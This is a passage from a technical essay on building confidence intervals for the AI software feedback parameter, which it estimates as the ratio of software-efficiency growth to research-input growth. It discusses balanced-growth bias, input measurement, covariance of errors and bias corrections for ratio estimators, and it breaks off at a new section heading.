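# Confidence intervals for the AI software feedback parameter when it is estimated as a ratio of growth rates

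## The feedback parameter and the ratio that estimates it

The feedback parameter, r, is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of the research effort behind it. Software here includes architectures, training methods, data and code, which is everything except the chips. Economists devised the parameter to study growth in whole economies and industries, and usually call it the returns to research effort. It matters for AI because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. If they come to do all of it, then in the simplest model, progress accelerates without new hardware when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. Forecasters call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion.

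Nobody can observe the feedback parameter r directly. A common shortcut is to estimate it by dividing the yearly growth rate of software efficiency by the yearly growth rate of research effort. Researchers know both rates only roughly, so the estimate needs a confidence interval, and intervals for ratios are harder to get right than intervals for either rate alone.

### The Jones law of motion

The parameter comes from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of a stock of ideas. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of estimation methods from the research organisation Epoch AI, write it as

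(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen since a reference year. If a task that took 100 units of compute in the reference year now takes 10, A has risen from 1 to 10. I is research input, the effort that produces this progress. Analysts measure it by counting researchers, papers or research compute, or by a weighted mix of these. The left-hand side is g_A, the proportional growth rate of A, and g_I is the proportional growth rate of I. Both are yearly changes in the natural logarithm, so a quantity that triples every year has a growth rate of ln 3, about 1.10.

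The exponent λ determines how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. Doubling I multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Doubling the number of researchers therefore doubles the pace of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for the same results. The exponent β determines how much harder improvements become as the easy ones are used up. Each doubling of A, with effort unchanged, multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β), which halves it if β = 1. The constant θ only sets the scale.

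Much of growth theory once took β to be zero, which would let a fixed number of researchers sustain exponential growth forever. If β is positive, sustaining the same growth takes more and more research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known evidence that β is positive. For instance, doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers today as it did in the early 1970s. The working-paper version (2017) estimates that research effort across the American economy has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth stayed level or declined.

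### From the law to a ratio

Suppose that A and I both grow at constant exponential rates. Economists call this balanced growth. The left-hand side of the law is then a constant, g_A. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln g_A = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I

Now differentiate with respect to time. The left side is constant, so its derivative is zero; ln θ drops out; and the derivatives of ln A and ln I are the two growth rates. What remains is 0 = −β g_A + λ g_I, and therefore

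r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

If A grows r times as fast as I, then A doubles r times each time I doubles, which is the verbal definition of r. Accumulated effort grows at the same rate as yearly effort on such a path, so the definition holds for either measure.

This result is appealing because it requires only two average growth rates, with no year-by-year series or statistical model. The division goes back to the work of Bloom and colleagues, who instead fixed λ at 1 and calculated β from how far research productivity had fallen while A rose. Their method gives r of about 0.32 for the American economy. Erdil and colleagues show that dividing the growth rates in the same data, 1.41% a year by 5.15%, gives 0.27, and that a full statistical fit gives about 0.25. These estimates are close enough to make the shortcut look safe, at least for the American economy.

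Epoch's researchers then applied the division to several kinds of software as a rough check on their fitted values. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, relies on the same comparison in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The paper concludes that AI software has probably been growing faster than the research workforce, which puts r above 1.

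### Why 1 is the threshold

Forethought's toy model illustrates the threshold. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, hence two months. Hardware is fixed, so as efficiency doubles, the same chips can run two AI researchers, then four, then eight. Whether the next doubling takes more or less time than the first depends on how many papers it needs.

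| Papers needed for each new doubling | Months taken by doublings 1 to 4 | r (with λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times the last | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 0.63 |
| 2 times the last | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 times the last | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 1.71 |

In the top row, the work grows faster than the workforce, and each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before. In the bottom row, the workforce grows faster than the work, and the doubling times shrink so quickly that their total never exceeds eight months. The model therefore reaches infinite efficiency at a finite date, though physical limits would stop the growth before then.

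Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets research effort equal to efficiency times a fixed stock of compute, I = cA. Substituting this into the Jones law turns the right-hand side into a constant times A^(λ−β), so as A rises, the growth rate rises if λ exceeds β (r > 1) and falls if λ is less than β (r < 1).

The ratio r determines only whether successive doublings get shorter or longer. How quickly they do so depends on the gap λ − β, which can differ between pairs of exponents with the same ratio. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses average values from three fields of AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and finds that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. With the same ratio but λ = 1, it would take about 82% as long. Close to the threshold, again with λ = 1, an r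 of 0.9 lengthens each doubling by 8% and an r of 1.1 shortens it by 6%. An observer would need several doublings to tell these two cases apart, although their long-run outcomes are quite different.

The threshold applies to a stylised case. Epoch AI points out that the model assumes cognitive labour alone drives progress. If researchers also need compute for experiments, and software gains do not reduce that need, the model overstates how easily an explosion could happen. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for when humans still do part of the work. In that case, r multiplied by how strongly research effort responds to AI capabilities and by how strongly capabilities respond to algorithmic efficiency must exceed 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds a separate requirement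 that the share of research tasks AI can do at all must grow fast enough. An r of 1.2 therefore means that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion under full automation, but other constraints still could.

### What balanced growth demands

The derivation needed g_A to be constant. Without that assumption the same differentiation gives

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ g_I − β g_A

which Cunningham and colleagues also use as their starting point. Rearranged, it shows how far off the division is:

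g_A/g_I = r − [d(ln g_A)/dt] / (β g_I)

The quotient is below r when software progress is speeding up and above r when it is slowing. If the input grows at 1.15 a year (a little more than tripling) and g_A shrinks by 10% a year, the quotient is too high by 0.09 when β = 1 and by 0.29 when β = 0.3. A bias of 0.29 could easily put the quotient above 1 when r is below 1. No interval built from the errors in g_A and g_I accounts for this bias, because measuring the growth rates more precisely would not reduce it.

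If input grows steadily, g_A drifts towards r times g_I, because diminishing returns lower g_A when it is above that level and growing input raises it when it is below. Near that level, the gap closes at a rate of λ g_I a year. With λ = 1 and input growing at 1.15, about two-thirds of any gap disappears within a year. For the open-source chess engine Stockfish, λ is roughly 0.4 and input grows at roughly 0.23, so the same correction takes about twelve years. Dividing Stockfish's growth rates gives about three times the fitted value.

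Erdil and colleagues prove a related result that does not require exponential growth. If input rises continuously, the true r approaches the average growth rate of A divided by the average growth rate of I as λ becomes large. This follows from the solution of the law, in which the rise in A^β over any period is proportional to the accumulated total of I^λ. When I is growing and λ is large, the latest values of I^λ make up most of that total, so A^β tracks current I^λ. As a rule of thumb, dividing the growth rates therefore works well when input rises steadily and λ is large.

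The theorem offers limited reassurance because it concerns the limit. Most economists also expect λ to be at most 1, because parallel researchers get in each other's way, and Tadepalli's model assumes this upper bound. For AI, the better defence of the ratio is that inputs grow fast, which makes the correction quick even at moderate λ. This defence depends on input growth staying steady. Cunningham and colleagues think the smooth historical pace of algorithmic progress makes it reasonable to divide the growth rates, but they do not expect that pace to stay smooth if AI starts to accelerate research. There are signs that inputs are already changing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

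### Growth rates divided, exponents divided

Two different calculations are called r. One is the quotient g_A/g_I. The other is the ratio λ̂/β̂, whose terms are estimated by fitting the Jones law to a time series. The two calculations use different features of the data. They agree on a balanced path with perfect data, but otherwise they can differ a good deal.

Fitting the exponents takes at least four dated values of A, together with the input series, and more if the noise also needs a model. The data must also depart from balanced growth. If A and I have both grown exponentially, their logarithms are perfectly correlated, so a regression can recover only the ratio and cannot separate the effect of more effort from the effect of harder problems. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 years of data in the two American series, which have a correlation of 0.974, carry about as much information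 on the separate exponents as three independent observations would. The irregularities that let a statistician estimate λ and β separately also make the ratio of growth rates a poor estimate of the feedback parameter.

Lists of published estimates tend to mix the two kinds. Tadepalli, for example, puts his own quotient of growth rates in the same table as the fitted ratio for Stockfish. Both kinds have an uncertain denominator, g_I for the quotient and β̂ for the fitted ratio. They therefore raise similar statistical problems, and most of the remedies work for both, but an error bar computed for one kind does not apply to the other.

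### Standard error, confidence interval, coverage

An estimate of r comes from one set of data, and a set with different noise would have given a different number. The standard error is the standard deviation the estimate would have if the data were generated again many times. Nobody can rerun the history of AI, so these repetitions are imagined ones in which other models were trained, other benchmarks were chosen and other measurement errors were made, while the true r stayed the same.

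A confidence interval is a range calculated from the data using a method that should contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. When errors are normally distributed, the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The Stockfish fit gave r = 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15, so Tadepalli gives a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12. The estimate is below the threshold of 1, but the interval extends above it, so the data are compatible with values of r on either side.

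Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the rule gives an interval that contains the true value, and it can be lower than the stated 95%. Suppose someone simulates 1,000 histories with a known r and computes a 95% interval from each. About 950 of the intervals should contain that r. If only 800 do, the rule's coverage is 80%, and anyone who relies on the stated 95% is more confident than the method warrants. Coverage describes the rule and not any single interval, because the interval 0.53 to 1.12 either contains the true value or does not. The 1.96 rule has coverage close to 95% for a simple average of many measurements, but it may not for a quotient, because the errors of a quotient need not follow a normal curve even when the errors of both its parts do.

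This matters more because the estimates are not far from 1. Cunningham and colleagues use ln 3 for both the numerator and the denominator and get exactly 1. Tadepalli divides 0.92 by 0.86 and gets 1.07, with a simulated 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. The fitted estimates that Chan and colleagues cite for three fields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, and two of their three 90% intervals contain 1. A 10% error in either growth rate can move Tadepalli's estimate below 1, and published estimates of g_A differ by a factor of about ten, according to Tadepalli.

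## The two growth rates, their errors and their covariance

Every confidence interval for g_A/g_I requires the same five numbers: the two growth rates, their standard errors s_A and s_I, and the covariance s_AI, which measures whether the two errors tend to move together. No published source lists all five, so anyone computing an interval has to assemble them first. Studies of software progress report yearly multiples or halving times, with intervals of various widths. Studies of research input often report a growth rate with no error.

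### From multiples to logarithms

A quantity that multiplies by m every year has a growth rate of ln m. Some sources instead give a halving time of h months for the compute needed to reach a fixed performance, which makes the rate 12 ln 2/h. A halving time of 8.4 months, for example, gives a rate of 0.99. Others give a total factor F over n years, which makes the rate ln F/n. Cunningham and colleagues put the fall in the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at a factor of 700 over 2019–2026, which gives a rate of 0.94. Percentage growth has to be converted to a multiplier first. Growth of 140% a year means multiplying by 2.4, so the rate is ln 2.4, or 0.88, not 1.40.

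To convert a growth rate's confidence interval to a standard error on the log scale, we take the logarithms of the central estimate and both ends of the interval. We then divide the distance from the central estimate to each end by 1.96 for a 95% interval, 1.64 for a 90% interval or 1.28 for an 80% interval. If the errors are normal on the log scale, both ends give the same standard error.

A single standard error often can't describe the uncertainty in a growth rate. Many estimates of r for AI rest on a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, which found that software efficiency rises 3× a year, with a 95% interval that now runs from 1.5× to 64×. In logs, the estimate is 1.10 and the interval runs from 0.41 to 4.16. The lower half of the interval is 0.69 wide, which implies a standard error of 0.35, while the upper half is 3.06 wide, which implies 1.56. Dividing the full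 width by 3.92 gives 0.96, which is too large for the lower half and too small for the upper.

No single s_A can represent such an interval, so the choice should depend on the use. If the estimate of r is above 1, the lower half of the interval is relevant because it shows how far g_A might fall below its estimate. If the estimate of r is a little below 1, as it will be here, the upper half matters more, and an s_A of 0.35 overstates the evidence against an r above 1.

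In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho gave his own best guess of 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. (Post-training is the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant or reasoner.) The interval is symmetric in logs because each bound differs from 10 by a factor of five. The growth rate is ln 10, or 2.30, and each half of the log interval is ln 5, or 1.61, so the standard error is 1.61/1.28 = 1.26. Mistaking the interval for a 95% one would give 0.82.

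### Published rates of software progress

The same review lists the other main estimates for language models, all from 2025. They come from a second study by Ho and colleagues, from Aaron Scher, and from Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker. The estimates are converted to logs below.

| Estimate | Multiple per year | g_A | Standard error, lower half | Standard error, upper half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
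| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× (95%: 1.5× to 64×) | 1.10 | 0.35 | 1.56 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× (95%: 2× to 40×) | 1.10 | 0.21 | 1.32 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6× (95%: 2× to 50× across model families) | 1.79 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simple regression | 20× (95%: 7× to 40×) | 3.00 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20× (80%: 2× to 200×) | 3.00 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
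| Ho, best guess, 2026 | 10× (80%: 2× to 50×) | 2.30 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

Rounding somewhat distorts the second row. Tadepalli quotes the same result on the log scale as 1.27, with an interval from 0.67 to 3.61. The multiple is therefore closer to 3.6× than to 3×, and the lower half of the interval implies a standard error of 0.31 instead of 0.21. Where a source gives growth rates directly, using them is better than converting a rounded multiple.

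The estimates differ partly because researchers use two methods. One fixes a level of capability, finds the models that reach it, and measures how fast the training compute they need has fallen. Few models qualify at any one level, so the estimated rate can be implausible. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute, which would imply progress of 5¹²×, or about 240 million-fold, a year. The other method fits a statistical model of capability, compute and time to many systems at once. It gives more stable estimates, but it relies on assumptions, such as that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date. Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could lower the rate in one such study by as much as a factor of nine.

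The growth rate also depends on what counts as software progress. Some innovations save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the measured gain appears only because laboratories kept building larger models. Tadepalli cites experiments that retrained old architectures with and without later improvements. They account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or 0.80 a year. Without the part that depends on scale, the gain is only 2.6-fold, or 0.09 a year. Chan and colleagues warn that confusing software with compute in this way biases r upward when it is used to predict what would happen if compute stayed constant. A standard error for g_A does not cover this problem, because the two figures measure different things.

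Tadepalli's numerator illustrates one way to pool such evidence. He gives half the weight to a rate of 1.17, which comes from the falling price of running models at a fixed score on a science test, after allowing for better hardware. Its 90% interval is 1.54× to 6.75× a year, so its standard error is 0.45. He splits the other half equally among 0.99 for language-model training, 0.92 for image recognition and the scale-independent 0.09. The weighted average is 0.92. For its error, he averages the four proportional errors and gets 40%, or about 0.37 log points.

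This average leaves out the disagreement between the four sources, which is as large as their individual errors. If one source is right and each weight is the probability that it is that source, the four central values have a standard deviation of 0.38, which raises the total to roughly 0.55.

An s_A of about 0.35 is therefore at the optimistic end. It matches the lower half of the 2024 interval and Tadepalli's pooled figure. It is also close to the standard error of 0.32 implied by the full width of the 2024 study's original interval, which put the halving time at 4.5 to 14.3 months. When Ho recalculated the interval with newer data, the central estimate hardly moved but the implied error tripled.

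### Research input as a weighted sum

AI research uses both people and computers, so g_I has to combine them. Write research input as I = F(K, L), where K is the compute that researchers use and L is their labour. Then

g_I = ε g_K + (1 − ε) g_L

where ε is the percentage by which input rises when research compute rises by 1%. Nobody observes ε directly, but a budget can reveal it. A laboratory that spends its money well will keep shifting dollars between chips and staff until the last dollar buys the same amount of research either way. From that point, 1% more compute adds research in proportion to what the laboratory spends on compute. If doubling both inputs also doubles research input, ε equals compute's share of the budget. The two weights then sum to 1.

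Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied this to OpenAI in 2025, using data from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 onwards. Spending on compute grew at 1.3 a year (about 3.7×) and staff at 0.85 a year (about 2.3×). They set the compute share at 0.67, so

g_I = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

With 1.10 for software progress, r is 1.10/1.15 ≈ 0.96. This is the return to people and compute together, so a forecast that holds compute fixed would have to reduce it further. Measuring research effort by counting published papers avoids the budget argument but gives no direct weight to compute.

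The compute share matters least to the sum, although it looks like the weakest number in it. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which gives a compute share of 0.59. Counting only research staff, and including their equity and a wider set of research costs, raises the share to about 0.75. That raises g_I only from 1.12 to 1.19, because compute and staff grew at similar rates. Each 0.1 increase in the share adds 0.045 to g_I.

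Other choices matter more, as the next table shows with g_A held at 1.10.

| Denominator | g_I | g_A/g_I |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill's central values | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Compute share of 0.59 | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| Compute share of 0.75 | 1.19 | 0.93 |
| Compute growth corrected for falling prices | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| Staff growth taken from the whole sector | 0.94 | 1.17 |

A price correction is needed because the 1.3 is growth in compute spending, while the formula uses growth in the quantity of compute. Cunningham and colleagues give the general rule that growth in research input equals growth in research spending minus growth in input prices. Tadepalli cites a rise of about 1.3× a year in the computation a dollar buys, or 0.26 in logs. Adding this to spending growth raises g_K to 1.56 and lowers r to 0.83.

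The last row concerns research outside OpenAI. The company's software draws on work at universities and other companies, where inputs have probably grown more slowly. According to Tadepalli, research and engineering staff across the sector grow by about 23% a year, a rate of 0.21. Substituting that for OpenAI's 0.85 raises r to 1.17, and slower growth in outside compute would raise it further. Chan and colleagues point out that leaving out neighbouring fields does not distort the estimate if their workforces grow as fast as the ones counted. Here they evidently grow more slowly, although nobody knows how much weight the outside work deserves.

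Total headcount can grow at a different rate from research staff. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, took staff numbers for four laboratories from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from sales or operations staff. The two growth rates are equal if researchers remain a constant fraction of employees. If that fraction fell from a half to a third over three years, as might happen when a laboratory starts selling products, total headcount would overstate the growth of research staff by 0.14 a year.

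### Adding the compute that AI researchers use

Cunningham and colleagues extend the weighted sum to three inputs: human researchers, compute for experiments, and inference compute for AI systems that do research. They weight each input's growth rate by its share of research spending. They put the growth rates of staff and experimental compute at about ln 3 each. Any weighted average of these two rates is then also about ln 3, so the unknown split of spending between them does not affect the sum.

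Growth in inference compute still contributes to g_I, the denominator of the ratio. The paper found no data on inference's share of spending or its growth, and assumes the share is still small enough to leave g_I at ln 3, or 1.10. That was probably reasonable for the years behind the 3× estimate of software progress, but it is less safe for 2026. OpenAI reported that AI coding's share of its research compute rose a hundredfold in six months, a growth rate of 9.2 a year. If inference averaged 1% of research spending over such a period, g_I would be about 1.18. At 5% it would be about 1.50, and with g_A still at 1.10 the ratio would drop from 1.00 to 0.73.

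The argument from budget shares also assumes that laboratories divide their spending well between chips and people. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that when laboratories do not, the shares reflect what managers believe about the value of each. Laboratories that cannot buy as many chips as they want, or that hire in a hurry, may be some way from the ideal split.

### A standard error for research input

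None of these sources gives a standard error for g_I. The closest is Tadepalli's range of 0.64 to 1.15 for input growth, around a baseline of 0.86 that counts only staff. The upper end is Ho and Whitfill's weighted sum, and the lower end is equally far below the baseline on a log scale. If every value in the range is equally likely on a log scale, the standard deviation of g_I is about 0.15. This reflects the choice between two measures of input and does not include the error in either measure.

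A standard error can instead come from the parts of the weighted sum. If the errors in compute growth, staff growth and the compute share are independent, then approximately

s_I² = ε² s_K² + (1 − ε)² s_L² + (g_K − g_L)² s_ε²

Suppose compute growth has an error of 0.35 and staff growth an error of 0.25. Reading the range of 0.59 to 0.75 as a 95% interval gives the share an error of 0.04. The three variance terms are then 0.055, 0.007 and 0.0003, so s_I is 0.25. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from compute growth, so better data on how fast OpenAI's research compute has grown would narrow the interval far more than better accounts of how it divides its budget.

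### Where covariance comes from

The two errors may also be correlated. If the same mistake makes g_A too low and g_I too high, both errors lower the estimate of r, so a negative covariance makes r less certain. If the covariance is positive, the errors partly cancel.

Using the same compute data for both growth rates tends to make their covariance negative. Analysts usually measure software progress as the growth in capability that training compute does not explain, so an overestimate of compute growth lowers g_A by the same amount. To estimate how easily compute can replace labour, Whitfill and Wu needed a series for research compute. They had no direct one, so they used one third of Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. If an analyst builds g_I from such a series, the same overestimate raises g_I by ε times as much. The covariance from this source is −ε s_T², where s_T is the standard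 error of training compute growth. With ε = 0.67 and s_T = 0.2, it is −0.027.

The fixed fraction of one third does not itself affect g_I, because a constant factor shifts every year's logarithm equally and does not change the slope. It would matter only if the true fraction had changed over time. Whitfill and Wu call the fraction the coarsest of their variables.

Estimating both growth rates over the same years more often raises their covariance than lowers it. In a boom year, laboratories may hire heavily and also release unusually efficient models. If that year falls at the end of both series, it steepens both slopes.

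With yearly data for both quantities, the residuals give an estimate of this second kind of covariance. Fit a straight line to ln A and another to ln I over the same n years, and call the residuals u and v. Each slope equals the true growth rate plus a weighted sum of that series' errors, with weights (t − t̄)/S, where t̄ is the middle of the period and S is the sum of (t − t̄)² over the years. Both slopes use the same weights. If errors in different years are independent, it follows that

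s_AI = [Σ u v/(n − 2)]/S

Replacing uv by u² gives s_A², and replacing it by v² gives s_I². An invented five-year example shows the arithmetic.

| Year | u (residual of ln A) | v (residual of ln I) | u × v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| 2 | −0.10 | −0.25 | 0.025 |
| 3 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.020 |
| 4 | −0.10 | 0.15 | −0.015 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The products sum to 0.070. Dividing by n − 2 = 3 and then by S = 10 gives s_AI = 0.0023. The standard errors are 0.068 and 0.067, so the correlation between the two errors is 0.51. Five years of data are too few to estimate this correlation precisely, and the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.9 to 0.99.

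Residuals also don't show the covariance from shared compute data when the error in the data is steady. If an analyst overstates compute growth by the same 10% every year, both fitted lines tilt, but the points still lie along them. This covariance can be found only by tracing which data went into each rate and calculating the effect, as with −ε s_T² above. If a study publishes only a growth rate and an interval, there are no residuals to pair. It is then sensible to set the covariance to zero and check how much the interval for r changes at correlations of −0.5 and 0.5.

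### Why the years must match

The identity r = g_A/g_I holds when both growth rates cover the same period. The periods in Ho and Whitfill's quotient do not quite coincide. Its numerator matches the 3× estimate, which comes from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, and its denominator describes OpenAI after November 2022. Tadepalli acknowledges a similar mismatch in his ratio, where the staff data start in late 2022 and the main efficiency data run from April 2024 to November 2025.

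Suppose the true r is 1, research input grew at 0.60 a year for ten years and then at 1.15, and software always grew at the same rate as input. A study of the ten slow years and one fast year would find average software growth of 0.65. Dividing this by the recent input growth of 1.15 gives 0.57, which looks like strong evidence against an explosion, but the shortfall from 1 comes entirely from using different periods. Dividing recent software growth by older input growth would instead overestimate r. More data within each period would not remove this bias, just as it would not remove the bias from unbalanced growth. When the periods overlap little, there are also few paired residuals for estimating the covariance.

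The two rates must also cover the same activities. Replacing 3× with Ho's best guess of 10× raises the quotient from 0.96 to 2.00. This is a factor of 2.1, because the quotient is a ratio of logarithms, though Ho's review describes the effect on estimates of r as several-fold. More importantly, the 10× includes post-training, and Ho thinks progress may have sped up as post-training grew. The denominator should then include the people, compute and AI labour that went into post-training over the same recent years, but no one has published that figure.

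### The running example

The following sections apply each method to the same numbers. The growth rates, 1.10 and 1.15, are Ho and Whitfill's and give a quotient of 0.96. The standard error of 0.35 for g_A comes from the lower half of the 2024 interval. The errors for g_I are illustrative, because Ho and Whitfill give none.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| g_A | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| g_I | 1.15 | 1.15 |
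| s_A | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| s_I | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| s_AI | 0 | 0 |
| Denominator z-score, g_I/s_I | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Case A suits readers who think laboratory data fairly measure research input and who worry mainly about their accuracy. Its 95% interval for g_I runs from 0.66 to 1.64, or from 1.9× to 5.2× a year, and includes both the price-corrected estimate of 1.33 and the estimate of 0.94 based on sector-wide staff. Case B suits readers who doubt that one laboratory can represent the research behind AI software. Its interval runs from −0.03 to 2.33, or from just under 1× to about 10× a year.

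Cases A and B both assume zero covariance, which is a simplification. If the correlation were 0.5 or −0.5, the magnitude of s_AI would be about 0.04 in case A and about 0.1 in case B.

The lower end of case B is odd, since nobody doubts that AI research has grown. But a normal distribution with mean 1.15 and standard error 0.60 still gives a probability of almost 3% that g_I is zero or negative, and a ratio is very unstable when its denominator can be close to zero.

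## Why a ratio of two noisy estimates is biased and heavy-tailed

Underestimating the denominator raises a ratio by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. Suppose research input truly grows at 1.15 a year, but its estimate is 0.90 half the time and 1.40 the other half, so the errors average zero. With software growth at exactly 1.10, the estimated ratio is 1.22 when input growth is underestimated and 0.79 when it is overestimated. The average is 1.00, but the true ratio is 0.96.

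Guillot (2017), in *Confidence interval for a ratio of parameters*, derives this upward bias from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of 1/D is larger than 1 divided by the average of D when D is positive and varies. The asymmetry grows as the denominator approaches zero. A normally distributed denominator can come arbitrarily close to zero, and the ratio then has no mean, so defining its bias takes some care.

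### The size of the bias

Write the two estimates as g_A(1 + x) and g_I(1 + y), where x and y are proportional errors that average zero. The quotient is r(1 + x)/(1 + y). If y lies between −1 and 1, then 1/(1 + y) equals 1 − y + y² − y³ and so on, and multiplying out gives

estimated ratio = r(1 + x − y − xy + y² + …)

Now average over repeated samples. The terms x and y vanish, y² averages s_I²/g_I², and xy averages s_AI/(g_A g_I). Ignoring the smaller terms that follow,

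bias ≈ r(s_I²/g_I² − s_AI/(g_A g_I))

The numerator's error, s_A, does not appear in the bias formula. It makes the ratio noisier but shifts its average only if it is correlated with the denominator's error. With zero covariance, the proportional bias is 1 divided by the square of the denominator's z-score. That gives a bias of 0.957 × (0.25/1.15)² = 0.045 in case A and 0.957 × (0.60/1.15)² = 0.26 in case B.

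Positive covariance reduces the bias because samples that overstate input growth then tend to overstate software growth too. The bias disappears when s_AI = r s_I², which means that when input growth is overestimated by 0.10, software growth is overestimated by r × 0.10 on average. If the covariance is larger than that, the bias is negative.

| Correlation between the two errors | Bias, case A | Bias, case B |
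|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.08 | +0.34 |
| 0 | +0.05 | +0.26 |
| 0.5 | +0.01 | +0.18 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | +0.12 |

In case A, a correlation of 0.68 between the numerator and denominator errors would remove the bias. In case B, no correlation can remove it, because the denominator's proportional error is larger than the numerator's. Negative covariance increases the bias. In case A, the covariance of −0.027 that arose earlier from shared compute data would raise it from 0.045 to 0.065.

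The figure for case B is unreliable because the terms left out of the formula are large. For independent normal errors, the next three corrections in case A are 0.006, 0.0015 and 0.0005, so omitting them changes the figure little. In case B they are 0.21, 0.29 and 0.55, the first close to the main term of 0.26 and the other two larger than it. Even in case A the terms start to grow after the eleventh. The series only converges when y is between −1 and 1, so estimated input growth must lie between zero and twice its true value. *Ratio Estimation in SIMS Analysis* (Ogliore, Huss and Nagashima, 2011) imposes the same condition on counts of atoms in a mass spectrometer. Any reasonable measurement there meets it, but a normal variable violates it some of the time, however small its standard error.

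Survey statisticians face a similar difficulty, since some of the samples they might draw violate the condition. David and Sukhatme (1974), in *On the bias and mean square error of the ratio estimator*, justify using the approximation anyway and bound its error. No such bound can exist for a normal denominator, which can take either sign, whereas survey quantities such as incomes or acreages are usually positive.

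*A New Bias-reducing Modification of the Finite Population Ratio Estimator* (Mussa, 1999) cites the statistician William Cochran's rule of thumb that the bias is small relative to the standard error if the denominator's proportional error is below 0.1. That requires a denominator z-score above 10, which neither case reaches. Still, the bias in case A is only about an eighth of the ratio's standard error of roughly 0.37.

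### Three corrections

Survey samplers often divide one sample average by another, and they have devised several ways to reduce the bias. The simplest is to estimate the bias from the formula and subtract it. M. Tin's estimator of 1965 does this:

r_Tin = (g_A/g_I) × (1 + s_AI/(g_A g_I) − s_I²/g_I²)

E. Beale's estimator of 1962 puts the two adjustments in a fraction:

r_Beale = (g_A/g_I) × (1 + s_AI/(g_A g_I)) / (1 + s_I²/g_I²)

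In case A, Tin's estimator gives 0.957 × 0.953 = 0.911 and Beale's gives 0.957/1.047 = 0.913, both of which round to 0.91. In case B they give 0.70 and 0.75, and a gap that wide is another sign that the expansion has broken down.

The jackknife, which Maurice Quenouille developed from 1949 and refined in 1956, needs the underlying data but no formula for the bias. It relies on the bias being roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. Half the data should then have twice the bias, so doubling the full-sample ratio and subtracting the average of the ratios from the two halves removes most of it. The usual version leaves out one observation at a time instead:

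r_J = n × (full-sample ratio) − (n − 1) × (average of the leave-one-out ratios)

Here are four invented years of data with the averages and standard errors of case A and no covariance.

| Year | Software growth | Input growth | Ratio for the year | Ratio of averages without that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 1.58 | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.72 | 2.38 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 1.58 | 0.31 | 1.29 |
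| 4 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 1.01 |
| Average | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.97 |

The jackknife estimate is 4 × 0.957 − 3 × 0.972 = 0.91, which agrees with the other two. It assumes that errors in different years are independent, and computing it requires more than a published growth rate and interval.

*Unbiased Ratio-Type Estimators* (Worthley, 1967) reviews how these methods compare. Tin found that Beale's estimator had the least bias, followed by Tin's own estimator and then the half-sample jackknife. Tin's estimator varied least from sample to sample. Some survey statisticians at the time thought the jackknife reduced bias too little to justify the extra computation, but the computation is no longer a serious obstacle.

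There is a good argument for not correcting the bias in a single estimate of r. In case A, the uncorrected ratio is below the true value in half of all samples and above it in the other half. Beale's estimator corrects the average by lowering every estimate, so it is too low about 55% of the time. The correction therefore doesn't help someone who wants to know whether r is above or below 1.

Correcting for bias matters more when someone combines many ratios. Worthley describes surveys that add up estimates from k separate groups, each with a small sample. If the biases all have the same sign, the bias of the total is about k times that of one group, while its standard error grows only with the square root of k.

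### Averaging ratios and dividing averages

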